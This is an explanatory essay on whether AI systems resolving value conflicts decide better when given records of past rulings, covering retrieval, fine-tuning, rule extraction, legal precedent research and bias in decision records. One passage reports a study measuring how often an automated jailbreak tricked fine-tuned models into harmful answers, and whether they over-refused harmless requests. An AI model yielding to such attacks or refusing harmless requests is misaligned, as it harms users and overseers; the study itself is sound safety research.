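# Does learning from past decisions help AI systems resolve conflicts between values?

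## The argument for learning from past decisions

Some AI systems settle disputes, or weigh one value against another, using a stored collection of cases that people have already decided. The idea is much older than computers. Common-law courts decide new cases by looking to old ones, and according to *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries treated moral questions the same way, a practice called casuistry. Computer scientists call the method case-based reasoning, and by the early 1990s they had set out its main steps, which are to find a similar past case, adapt its solution and store the result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the method easier to apply because they can process a dispute written in ordinary prose. The American Arbitration Association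 already has an AI arbitrator. It is less clear whether past cases improve such a system's decisions, especially when two values conflict.

Suppose a housing co-operative's committee has ruled on 200 disputes, all about noise or pets. For each dispute it wrote down the facts, the outcome and sometimes its reasons. This collection is a *record*. In one ruling the committee let a woman who lived alone keep a large guard dog after a burglary, although the barking bothered her neighbours. In others it made residents end their parties by ten. The rulings reflect *norms*, which are standards for what should be done, whether or not anyone has written them down. The co-operative may have posted "No loud music after ten" in the laundry room, but probably nobody has written down "A frightened resident may put the neighbours to some trouble."

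A household that keeps losing parcels to thieves fits a doorbell camera, which also films the front door of the family across the landing. The family objects. This is a *value conflict*, in which two things worth protecting, here one household's safety and another's privacy, support different decisions. The committee has never ruled on a camera. If it allows this one because it allowed the guard dog, it treats the dog ruling as a *precedent*, a past case used as a reason to decide a new one the same way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025), which compares how judges decide cases with how developers train AI, starts from an old dictionary definition under which a precedent can serve as either an example or a rule. If the dog ruling is a rule ("safety comes before the neighbours' comfort"), it covers the camera, but if it is an example, it covers only what is sufficiently like a barking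 dog.

### Three ways to use the record

To have a language model draft its ruling, the committee could use *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Someone turns each of the 200 rulings into a pair, with the facts as the input and the outcome as the label, the answer the model should give. For each pair, the training program calculates the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcome, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. After several passes through the pairs, the model receives only the facts of the camera dispute and produces a ruling. Because the influence of the 200 cases is spread through the whole model, it is hard to tell which of them influenced the result.

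*Retrieval* leaves the model unchanged. A search program converts the facts of each past case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the camera dispute and picks out the few cases whose numbers are closest. The model then receives the rulings in those cases, along with the new facts and an instruction to decide. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) also prompts a model with past decisions. Feng and colleagues keep their collection of cases outside the model so that many models can use it. The committee can also add a ruling on the day it makes it, and can check which rulings the model was given. But the model's decision now depends heavily on which cases the search finds. The facts of the camera dispute mention doors, bells and a landing, so the program may well return three quarrels over doorbells that ring at night and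 miss the guard dog case, the only one that set a resident's safety against her neighbours' comfort.

The committee could also turn the record into written rules and give the model those. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) automates this for a related kind of record, people's choices between pairs of texts. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, a second program groups similar ones, and the procedure tests the candidates and keeps those that pass. Success is measured by how many of the original choices a model can reproduce from the principles alone. Residents can read, argue about and amend such a list, which they cannot do with a fine-tuned model.

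They may overestimate what they are reading, though. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same lists of principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose between two chatbot answers. In the other, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer favoured by the majority won. The two procedures picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Filtering the principles and rewriting the weaker ones raised the figure only to 78%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to flat lists leaving out how to resolve conflicts between principles, so whoever applies the list has to decide. This is a problem for the co-operative, because its 200 rulings might yield both "residents may take reasonable steps to feel safe" and "residents may not intrude on each other's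 homes", and the camera falls under both.

Whichever method the committee chooses, the model will already have been trained on an enormous body of text, including court judgments, advice columns and many arguments about neighbours. Caputo compares this material to the general background of the law, and fine-tuning to the precedents that bear directly on a case. He also cites an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The researchers conceded that this left the model to interpret "good for humanity", and that its interpretation presumably came from the text of its first training.

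So a system said to have decided "without historical data" has usually decided only without this record. Comparing its decisions with and without the record measures what 200 rulings add to the vast stock of other people's judgments it already draws on. The rulings can add the most where the co-operative's norms are unusual, and may add very little where they are ordinary.

### Four things "better" can mean

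Agreement with past deciders is the easiest kind of improvement to measure. A tester holds back some of the 200 rulings and has the system decide those cases from their facts. The *agreement score* is the share of those cases in which the system reaches the recorded outcome. The camera case has no recorded outcome, so the tester can only guess what the committee would have said. Suppose it would have said yes, because its members nearly always sided with whoever felt unsafe.

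Consistency means deciding like cases alike. A system that refused every doorbell camera on every landing would be perfectly consistent, but it would disagree with the old committee each time. Sometimes a system cannot both be consistent and match the committee's rulings. If the committee allowed a terrier in March and refused an indistinguishable one in June, no system can match both rulings and treat the terriers alike.

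The residents, not the committee, determine whether a decision is accepted. They might be happy with a compromise that appears in no past ruling, such as a camera angled to film only its owner's doormat. They also care how the decision was made. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people regard a policy as legitimate even though they disagree with it, because they helped decide it. By contrast, it also describes how volunteer moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went on strike over a rule about AI-generated content that the company had imposed without consulting them. The residents could therefore accept or reject the same ruling on the camera depending on who had a say in it.

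A decision can also be right or wrong. If the only person the camera films is an unpopular tenant whose comings and goings half the building would like to know about, allowing it could still wrong the tenant, even if the old committee would have allowed it, the system allows all such cameras, and the residents are delighted. This doesn't depend on a particular theory of ethics, only on the possibility that a community can make a mistake. Someone who doubts that moral questions have right answers could ask instead what the residents would endorse if they knew all the facts and had thought them through. No test set contains the answer, which is presumably why experimenters so often measure agreement instead.

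### The five premises

With these distinctions in hand, the argument for giving a system the record goes as follows.

1. The record reveals the norms that past deciders applied.
2. Those norms were acceptable.
3. They are still acceptable.
4. A system can extend them to unfamiliar cases.
5. The trade-offs that past deciders made between values settle new conflicts between values.

Therefore, access to the record improves the system's decisions.

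How much an advocate has to defend depends on what "improves" means. If it means agreeing with the old committee, the advocate only has to show that the record reveals the committee's norms and trade-offs and that the system can apply them to new facts. The norms need not have been decent, since a system could match a bigoted committee very closely. Consistency requires even less, because a system could settle on any one reading of the record and keep to it. Acceptance depends mostly on what today's residents think of the norms. Only the claim that decisions come nearer to being right needs all five premises. An advocate who measures agreement and then claims better decisions has assumed, without showing it, that the norms were acceptable and still are.

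In the camera case, the argument depends mostly on the premise about trade-offs. The guard-dog ruling shows roughly how much barking the committee would have neighbours tolerate for one woman's safety. For the argument to work, the ruling must also show something about how much filming neighbours should tolerate, but nobody on the committee was thinking about filming when they made it.

"Improves" also implies a comparison with what the model would do without the record. If the model would have reached the same ruling from its first training alone, all five premises could be true and the record would still have improved nothing. But the premises don't have to hold in every case. A record that misleads the system in one case out of twenty may still lead to better rulings than the model would reach unaided. The argument depends on how often each premise holds, and for which kinds of case.

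### What cases offer that rules do not

The usual alternative to a record of past decisions is a set of written rules or principles. For example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback from another model, which judges answers against a written list of principles. Advocates of learning from past decisions raise a serious objection to this approach. They argue, in large part, that written principles lack detail.

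The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose account Caputo uses, held that general words have a clear core of meaning and a vague fringe. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a lorry, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's scooter. Lengthening the rule does not remove the difficulty, because the added words have vague fringes too. Past applications fill in what the wording leaves open. Caputo argues that a model told to be "just" relies on whatever its initial training attached to the word, whereas a model given a set of just decisions can search them for a pattern. The people who chose those decisions can then better predict what the model will do.

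Feng and colleagues illustrate how much a short rule can miss. In six workshops, they asked 20 legal experts how an AI should respond to requests for legal advice, such as one from a mobile-game company that sells its users' data. The experts' answers depended on where the company operated, whether some players were minors, what sort of data it collected and whether its advertisers collected data too. The researchers then had GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, write variants of each case that changed such details, for members of the public to judge. The answer in the camera dispute would no doubt also depend on details, such as whether the camera records sound, how long it keeps the footage and who can watch it. A rule-writer can cover such points, but has to think of them first. *Case Repositories* proposes a procedure and does not test whether a model decides better with the result.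 Its judgments are newly gathered for the purpose, so outdated norms are much less of a concern than with the co-operative's 200 old rulings.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They wanted models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, so they fine-tuned small open models on reasoning that applied either a detailed safety code or a brief code with illustrative cases to the same set of requests. An automated method of tricking models into harmful answers worked against LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in 44% of attempts before training, 38% after training with the detailed code, and 30% after training with cases. The case-trained model was also more helpful with harmless requests. With a second model, the same attack succeeded 80% of the time after training with the detailed code and 79% after training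 with cases, though a different attack showed a wider gap.

These results favour examples over long lists of rules, but the co-operative's situation is quite different. The cases came with a shorter code, so part of the gain may be due to brevity. The researchers also chose the cases to illustrate good behaviour, whereas a real record contains whatever the deciders did.

Learning from past decisions is also attractive because it makes rulings more consistent. Residents who know the past rulings can predict the next one and plan around it. Precedents restrain the decider too, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in work that Caputo discusses at length. Sunstein's example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the United States Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes used analogies, but on Sunstein's reading he reasoned from the public welfare, a principle so general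 that it could justify almost anything. Sunstein argues that Holmes never checked this principle against the narrower ones that might explain the cases he invoked. A judge who must reconcile each ruling with many earlier ones has less freedom to rely on such a broad principle.

Casuistry, on the other hand, got its bad name for roughly the opposite reason. Critics, including Adam Smith, thought it was open to manipulation. Any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a clever reasoner with enough cases can usually find one that supports the conclusion they want. Caputo grants that cases alone cannot determine which similarities matter, and he recommends using them together with principles. (He has since begun working with the group behind *Case Repositories*, so he is not quite a disinterested judge of it.) Feng and colleagues likewise offer their cases as a complement to written principles.

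Perhaps the most interesting advantage is political, because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a case. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept an outcome and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper question. In a dispute over a camera at a flat's front door, one resident may care about property rights, another may fear surveillance, and a third may only want the neighbours to get along. They may never agree on how to rank safety and privacy, but all three might agree that the camera should be allowed to film the doormat and not the door opposite.

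Kuo and colleagues tested a version of this in two university courses, where students wrote the rules on using generative AI in their own coursework. Their system had students discuss and vote on particular uses, which helped them see whether they disagreed about the wording of a rule or about how a case should be decided. These students reached greater consensus and supported their policies more strongly than students whose system did not structure the use of cases. The instructors and students later refined the policies and officially adopted them. But the students had decided the cases themselves and were going to be subject to the resulting policies. A resident who moved into the co-operative last year had no part in any of the 200 rulings, so any agreement the rulings reflect is among other people.

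## What a recorded decision reveals about the norm behind it

Suppose a clerk describes every dispute in the co-operative by ten yes/no features, such as whether the nuisance happens at night, whether an animal causes it and whether someone fears for their safety. These features allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different cases. If the committee's 200 rulings all concern different cases, 824 cases have no ruling. A rule here is anything that assigns "allow" or "refuse" to all 1,024 cases, and it fits the record if it matches the committee's 200 rulings. It can assign either outcome to each of the other 824 cases, so 2⁸²⁴ rules, a number with 249 digits, fit the record.

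These rules also split evenly on every open case. For each rule that allows the doorbell camera, another forbids it but gives the same result in every other case. If the committee rules on one more case, half the rules are eliminated, but the rest still split evenly on the next. Someone who considered all the rules that fit the record equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the 201st dispute from the first 200 rulings. This is a problem for the first premise, that the record reveals the norms past deciders applied.

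In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about science, using an invented colour. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about the emeralds that miners dig up after the date. Goodman asked why the evidence should favour "green". The co-operative's equivalent is the rule "safety comes before quiet until January, and quiet before safety afterwards", which fits the old rulings as well as "safety comes before quiet" does.

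In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a more disturbing doubt than Goodman's. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might mean addition by "plus", or might mean an operation that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Goodman asked what an observer can infer, but Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact to infer, since the person's past answers fit both operations and so, the sceptic argues, does everything in her mind. Even if the sceptic is wrong about arithmetic, there may be no fact about whether the committee's norm on safety extends to cameras if none of its members ever thought about filming.

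### The preference for simple rules

The usual reply is that nobody treats all the rules as equally likely. Most of the 2⁸²⁴ are too complicated for any committee to state. If the committee's rule depends on at most two of the ten features, there are only 472 candidates: 2 that ignore the facts, 20 that depend on one feature and 450 that depend on two. Any two of these disagree about at least 256 of the 1,024 cases, so rulings on 200 randomly chosen cases would almost certainly eliminate all but one. Prior knowledge narrows the candidates further. A language model trained on text that included thousands of quarrels between neighbours will assign little probability to a norm that reverses in January.

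A program can't learn anything from examples without some preference among possible rules, such as one for simpler rules. But relying on a preference for simple rules assumes that norms are simple, and many have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. A norm might ban large dogs but allow assistance dogs, unless the dog has bitten someone. An exception that requires six of the ten features to take particular values covers 16 of the 1,024 cases, so it would apply to about three of 200 randomly chosen rulings. A program that strongly favours simple rules will tend to treat those three as the committee's mistakes.

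Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. A language with a basic word for "grue" needs a long definition, with a date in it, to express "green". Likewise, if the committee was in fact lenient towards residents who had served on it, but the clerk's ten features leave out committee service, no simple rule using those features will describe the committee's decisions.

The reply also makes an assumption about the deciders, which is harder to remove. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a program designed to infer what a person wants from what they do. They give the program perfect information about how the person would act in every situation, as if the committee had ruled on all 1,024 cases. The program still has to separate the person's aims from the process, errors included, that turns those aims into actions.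 Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any aims are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable process to connect them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations makes this problem worse. Three of the simplest explanations of the committee's rulings are that it wanted nothing and followed a fixed routine, that it wanted exactly the rulings it made and achieved them perfectly, and that it wanted the opposite and failed every time. A sensible resident would say that the members cared about safety and quiet but were sometimes tired or played favourites, which takes longer to state. Reversing both the aims and the decision process in that explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the committee hated safety. The argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, so it needs a "reasonable" programming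 language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal.

They conclude that telling an aim from an error requires assumptions about what people value or how they err, and that observation alone cannot supply these. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share many such assumptions. A language model has presumably picked up many of them from its initial training, but these assumptions may mislead it where the co-operative's norms are unusual. This matters to someone who hopes the system will apply the committee's norms more faithfully than its tired members did, though not to someone who only wants a high agreement score.

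### What written reasons add

If the committee wrote "she lives alone and burglars have broken in once" under the guard-dog ruling, a reader knows which of the ten features to look at and can ignore most of the rest. The reason also suggests how far the ruling generalises. If the committee had instead written "the dog barks only in the daytime", the same outcome would support the camera's owner much less.

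Lawyers have long disagreed about how much of a precedent's force comes from its reasons. Later courts must follow the ground of a decision but not the judge's passing remarks, and theorists have tried to state this obligation in exact, formal terms. Lord Halsbury held that the judge's arguments bind later courts. The jurist Arthur Goodhart replied that many judgments contain little or no reasoning, so the binding part must be the facts together with the outcome.

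Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, tested which view better describes the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments set out facts and arguments separately. They trained classifiers, small language models by today's standards, to predict which articles of the European Convention the court would find violated. One classifier saw only the facts of the new case. Two others also saw the outcomes of the earlier cases the court cited, one with those cases' facts and the other with their arguments. The training set had 7,627 cases and the test set had 982.

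The researchers scored each classifier by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the court's actual decision. Lower scores are better. The score was 2.99 with the new case's facts alone, 2.81 with the precedents' facts added, and 2.68 with the precedents' arguments added instead. So the precedents' facts removed about 6% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and their arguments removed about 10%.

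This favours keeping reasons in a record, though some 90% of the uncertainty remained either way. Valvoda and colleagues had to cut the precedents short, so the classifiers read only a few hundred words of them. Past facts helped more than past arguments for six of the Convention's core articles, including the right to life, although the numbers were too small for a firm test. This may be because judges have not yet settled on a method for those articles. The classifiers were also given precedents that the judges had chosen, whereas a system facing a new dispute has to find its own. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a study of searching the same court's case law, also supports recording reasons. Searches worked better on the reasoning sections of past judgments than on their facts or on whole documents. A search of the committee's reasons might therefore find the guard dog case, whereas a search of its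 facts would return three cases about noisy doorbells.

However, judges do not always report what influenced their decisions, which makes their stated reasons less useful. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal to decide. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured one side, as well as legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while judges upheld the decision under appeal at rates that differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and questions of policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. A system trained on those reasons would learn to cite the precedent, even though it made no visible difference to the decisions.

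Spamann and Klöhn's experiment involved only 32 judges, and its finding has not held up everywhere. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, ran a larger experiment with 61 federal judges and a case about a car accident, and found no evidence that sympathy for a party affected the decisions. But they found at best weak evidence that the law affected them either, which casts doubt on whether reasons that consist mostly of law explain the decisions. In China, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, again found that factors outside the law could influence serving judges, and that judges may use various legal techniques to justify the results.

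An institution's rules sometimes keep a reason out of the record. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) explains that Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. If a precedent did influence a judge, the judge could not give it as the ground in the written judgment.

Who writes the reasons, and when, also matters. In Liu's *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), judges in China who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by a stimulus meant to bias them. Delegating the writing reinforced the bias. This is troubling because Liu and Li's *How do judges use large language models?* (2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges reach an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the text. An AI system that learns from such records is learning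 partly from another model's justifications of outcomes that judges had already chosen.

Many decisions have few or no written reasons, as Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*. The co-operative could start requiring them, but that might change the rulings. Judges who had to justify their decisions in writing kept closer to formal legal norms and relied less on their own sense of fairness, according to *Judicial Decision Making*, a research summary from Bar-Ilan University. If committee members behave similarly, rulings with reasons reflect somewhat different norms from rulings without them, and a system that learns only from the fuller entries will apply the rules more strictly than the committee did.

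### Judging facts and judging violations

The co-operative could try to avoid all this by collecting plain facts. It might show people photographs of dogs, ask whether each dog is large or looks aggressive, and have a program apply the pet rules to the answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using four invented codes that included a pet code for an apartment building. An item broke a code if it had any one of three features.

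| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations when people judged only the features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | high skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | under 8 percentage points |
| Comments | negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics; threats; obscene language | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
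| Pets | large; poorly groomed; aggressive in appearance | 15 to 20 points |

Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. People in the descriptive condition ticked which of the three features were present, without knowing about the code, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. People in the normative condition read the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer. In total, the researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

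The people who judged only features gave answers that implied more violations under all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. They also reported 11 of the 12 features more often. Under the meal code, 37.8% of items received significantly different judgments in the two conditions, and the figure was 63% among meals whose features people already disagreed about. For comments, only 3.5% of all items received significantly different judgments.

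Extra context did not explain the difference between the groups. An outfit can be revealing at the office and unremarkable at a party, so a third group judged the features after learning the setting, such as an office or school. Its answers still differed from those of the normative group. Asking for the features before the verdict had no significant effect, nor did asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistake could harm someone, whereas a mistake about a dog's size would not.

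They then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested how well the classifiers predicted whether people would judge new items to be violations. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, switching to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise (wrong answers in the training data) or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For the comments, replacing the smaller model with a larger one but keeping factual labels improved accuracy by about 2%, while keeping the smaller model but switching to normative labels improved it by about 5.5%. The differences for comments were not significant in every test.

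This is encouraging for advocates of learning from past decisions. A real ruling shows how strictly people apply a written code when someone may suffer for it, which neither the code nor a list of facts can show. So a collection of labels is not automatically a record of decisions. If the co-operative bought a set of dog photographs that strangers had tagged "large" and "aggressive", and trained a model on the violations those tags imply, the model would probably reject dogs that the residents would have let in.

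"Accurate" here means agreeing with the people who judged violations, so someone who thinks those people were too lenient could prefer the factual labels. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to find the facts first or to judge first and justify afterwards. The codes were also very simple, and the answers had no real consequences. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller in an ordinary mix of cases. The classifiers were small and learned from only 2,000 items per code.

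The labellers were crowd workers too, and experts may judge differently. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) gave the same case to 31 US federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy for a party and not with the law, whereas the students followed the law regardless of sympathy. A record of the students' answers would therefore misrepresent how judges decide.

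Later experiments with large language models address related questions but don't repeat this comparison. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), several models judged whether people in short stories had broken a rule. Like human answers, the models' answers depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose. Changing the instructions and the answer scale shifted the answers, but they still depended on both. A current model may well do better than the 2023 classifiers at judging a violation directly. These results don't show whether it would reach the same verdict if someone asked it only about the features and then applied the code mechanically.

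*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) tests a different contrast, between what each person should get and what each is likely to get in the real world. Deleting "should" from the first question hardly changed how far apart a model's two sets of answers were. Deleting "likely" from the second brought them closer together, as the models drifted towards answering what ought to happen. For the open model GPT-OSS 120B, the separation score fell from 0.51 to 0.06. Someone who asks a model to predict the committee's ruling on the camera may therefore get the model's own opinion unless they make it very clear that they want a prediction.

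### Which disputes reach a ruling

Most quarrels between neighbours never come before a committee. Someone apologises, or moves the speaker away from the wall. The 200 rulings cover only what was left, and people do not settle at random. (Nor do deciders always learn how a decision turned out, as when a lender refuses a loan and never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, but that is a separate gap.)

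Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave the classic account of which lawsuits go to trial. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model. Imagine every dispute as a point on a line, placed according to how badly the defendant behaved. The law draws a boundary somewhere on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case at or beyond it. Both sides know where the boundary is, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. They go to trial when

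*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*ₚ and *P*_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, *S* their combined cost of settling and *J* the sum at stake.

Trials concentrate on close cases. Suppose £10,000 is at stake and a trial costs £2,000 more than settling. The parties then go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If the plaintiff places the case on the boundary between winning and losing, she puts her chance at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favourable to himself puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now suppose both estimates are two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour. The parties disagree about the facts as much as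 before, but the plaintiff puts her chance at about 2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%, so they settle because the gap is only about 2 points.

Priest and Klein also made the bolder claim that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, only cases very near the boundary reach trial. If both sides have equal amounts at stake, plaintiffs would then win about half of those cases, wherever the boundary lies. If they were right, complainants would win about half the time whether the co-operative's committee was harsh or lenient, and we could learn nothing about the norm from their success rate.

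Most studies contradict this bolder conclusion, finding that plaintiffs do not win half their trials. Priest and Klein inferred that 99% of American lawsuits settled from the fact that only 1% went to trial, but judges dispose of many others without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at about two-thirds, and say that elsewhere it is often 20% or lower. With so many cases unsettled, the parties' estimates cannot be as accurate as the fifty-percent prediction requires. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), also by Klerman and Lee, argues that because selection is only partial, win rates can still support some conclusions about the law. Selection remains a problem for commercial tools that learn from court records. *Making Legal Decisions and Managing Legal Risks in an AI World* (Celona, Heggemann and Seiver, 2025) describes a demonstration by the legal-analytics service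 Lex Machina in which 3 of 149 relevant cases had gone to trial.

The claim that tried cases differ from settled ones is much better supported, but the differences do not all run in one direction. Klerman and Lee describe a study of medical malpractice claims in which independent experts read the files. Claims that involved a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and claims without one 23% of the time. Other models of litigation predict this pattern when defendants know more than plaintiffs, because defendants who know they are at fault settle. The difference ran the other way in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland,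 Klerman and Lee, 2018) found settlements and court awards in New York so similar that there may be little or no selection there.

So the committee can't correct its record with a general formula and would have to find out why its own residents settle. If Priest and Klein are right about the co-operative, the record contains mostly close cases, which is useful because they show fairly precisely where the committee drew the line. But the committee might have decided those cases differently on another day, so their labels are the least reliable ones a system could learn from.

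Norms that everyone accepts may never appear in the recorded rulings, because nobody disputes them. No resident has needed a ruling on whether a neighbour may use power tools in the stairwell at night, for example. A language model will have learned that norm in its initial training, but an undisputed local custom, such as leaving the courtyard to the children until six, appears in neither that training nor the 200 rulings. An agreement score won't reflect the omission, because the test cases come from the same 200 rulings.

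## Bias in records of past decisions

A system could learn the co-operative's norms correctly from the 200 rulings and still repeat an injustice. The argument's second premise rules this out by assuming that the norms were acceptable. People who doubt that premise usually say the record is biased, but "biased" can mean three different faults, which need different remedies.

*Biased decisions* misapply a reasonable norm to some people. For example, every party in the building has to end by ten, but the committee fines students who run late and only warns former committee members. A *biased norm* is itself unjust. Suppose the committee upholds every complaint about the smell of frying spices and dismisses every complaint about the smell of roast beef. It may treat all households that fry spices alike and still burden people from some backgrounds for no good reason. (Norms that seemed fair to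 nearly everyone at the time and only later came to look unjust are a separate problem.) In a *biased sample*, some people's cases are missing. The committee hears disputes on Tuesday evenings, when the building's nurses and night porters are at work, so nobody has ever complained to it about drilling at noon. Even if each ruling is fair, a system that learns from the record will find many rulings about noise at night but none about noise that disturbs people who sleep by day.

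The committee can correct biased decisions by its own standards, because the party rule shows how it should have treated the students. To correct a biased norm, it needs a standard from outside the record. New labels cannot repair a biased sample, because the missing cases have no rulings to relabel and someone has to collect them.

These faults are harder to tell apart in practice. The committee's leniency towards former members might be favouritism or one of its norms, and as Armstrong and Mindermann argue, its rulings alone cannot settle which. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a similar ambiguity at a bank whose data show men and women repaying loans at different rates. The difference may be real, as a result of discrimination elsewhere in society, or the bank may have measured repayment wrongly. If the measurements are wrong, most ways of adjusting the model's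 finished predictions fail to make them fair, but withholding applicants' gender from the model or forcing equal approval rates does work. However, the bank cannot tell from the loan data alone whether its measurements are wrong.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Dr Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview, aiming to save work and make selection more consistent. Lowry and Macpherson recount in *A blot on the profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that Franglen analysed how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a correlation of 90 to 95% with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

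The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic merits. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that this bias came from the selectors and that the program added none. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case under the heading "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem". Franglen worked out the program's rules by hand, but a system trained on the selectors' gradings would also have been built to reproduce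 them.

The close match with the selectors could not have revealed the discrimination. Suppose the selectors turned down 60 of 2,000 applicants because of sex or race. A program that copies every decision agrees with them 100% of the time. A fair program that interviews those 60 and copies the other decisions scores 97%, or 94% if interviews are limited and 60 other applicants lose theirs. A careless program that gets 60 random applicants wrong also scores 97%. So removing the bias lowers the score, and a fair program can score the same as a careless one.

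The school's intake did not look suspicious either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and its record on race was better than that of most London medical schools.

Testers therefore have to compare how a system treats each group. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, point out that models with similar overall performance often differ markedly on individual cases, and so may treat groups differently. Developers may therefore be able to choose a fairer model from several that match the record about equally well. But requiring close agreement with the record limits that choice. At St George's, requiring 99% agreement would have ruled out every program that corrected all 60 decisions.

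### How a small gap becomes a large one

A program can also make a record's bias worse. Suppose past deciders granted 55% of requests from group A and 45% of requests from group B, the groups are the same size, and the program knows nothing about a request except which group it came from. If the program grants a fraction *q* of group A's requests, the share on which it agrees with the deciders is, on average,

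0.55*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) = 0.45 + 0.10*q*

Agreement rises with *q*, so the program agrees most often if it grants every request from group A. By the same reasoning, it agrees most often on group B if it refuses every request, which widens the gap between the groups from 10 points to 100.

| What the program does | Granted in A | Granted in B | Gap | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the likelier outcome | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 55% |
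| Draws lots at the recorded rates | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50.5% |
| Ignores the group and grants half by lot | 50% | 50% | none | 50% |
| Grants everything | 100% | 100% | none | 50% |

The program with the widest gap also has the highest agreement score, so a developer who chooses by that score will pick the most discriminatory program.

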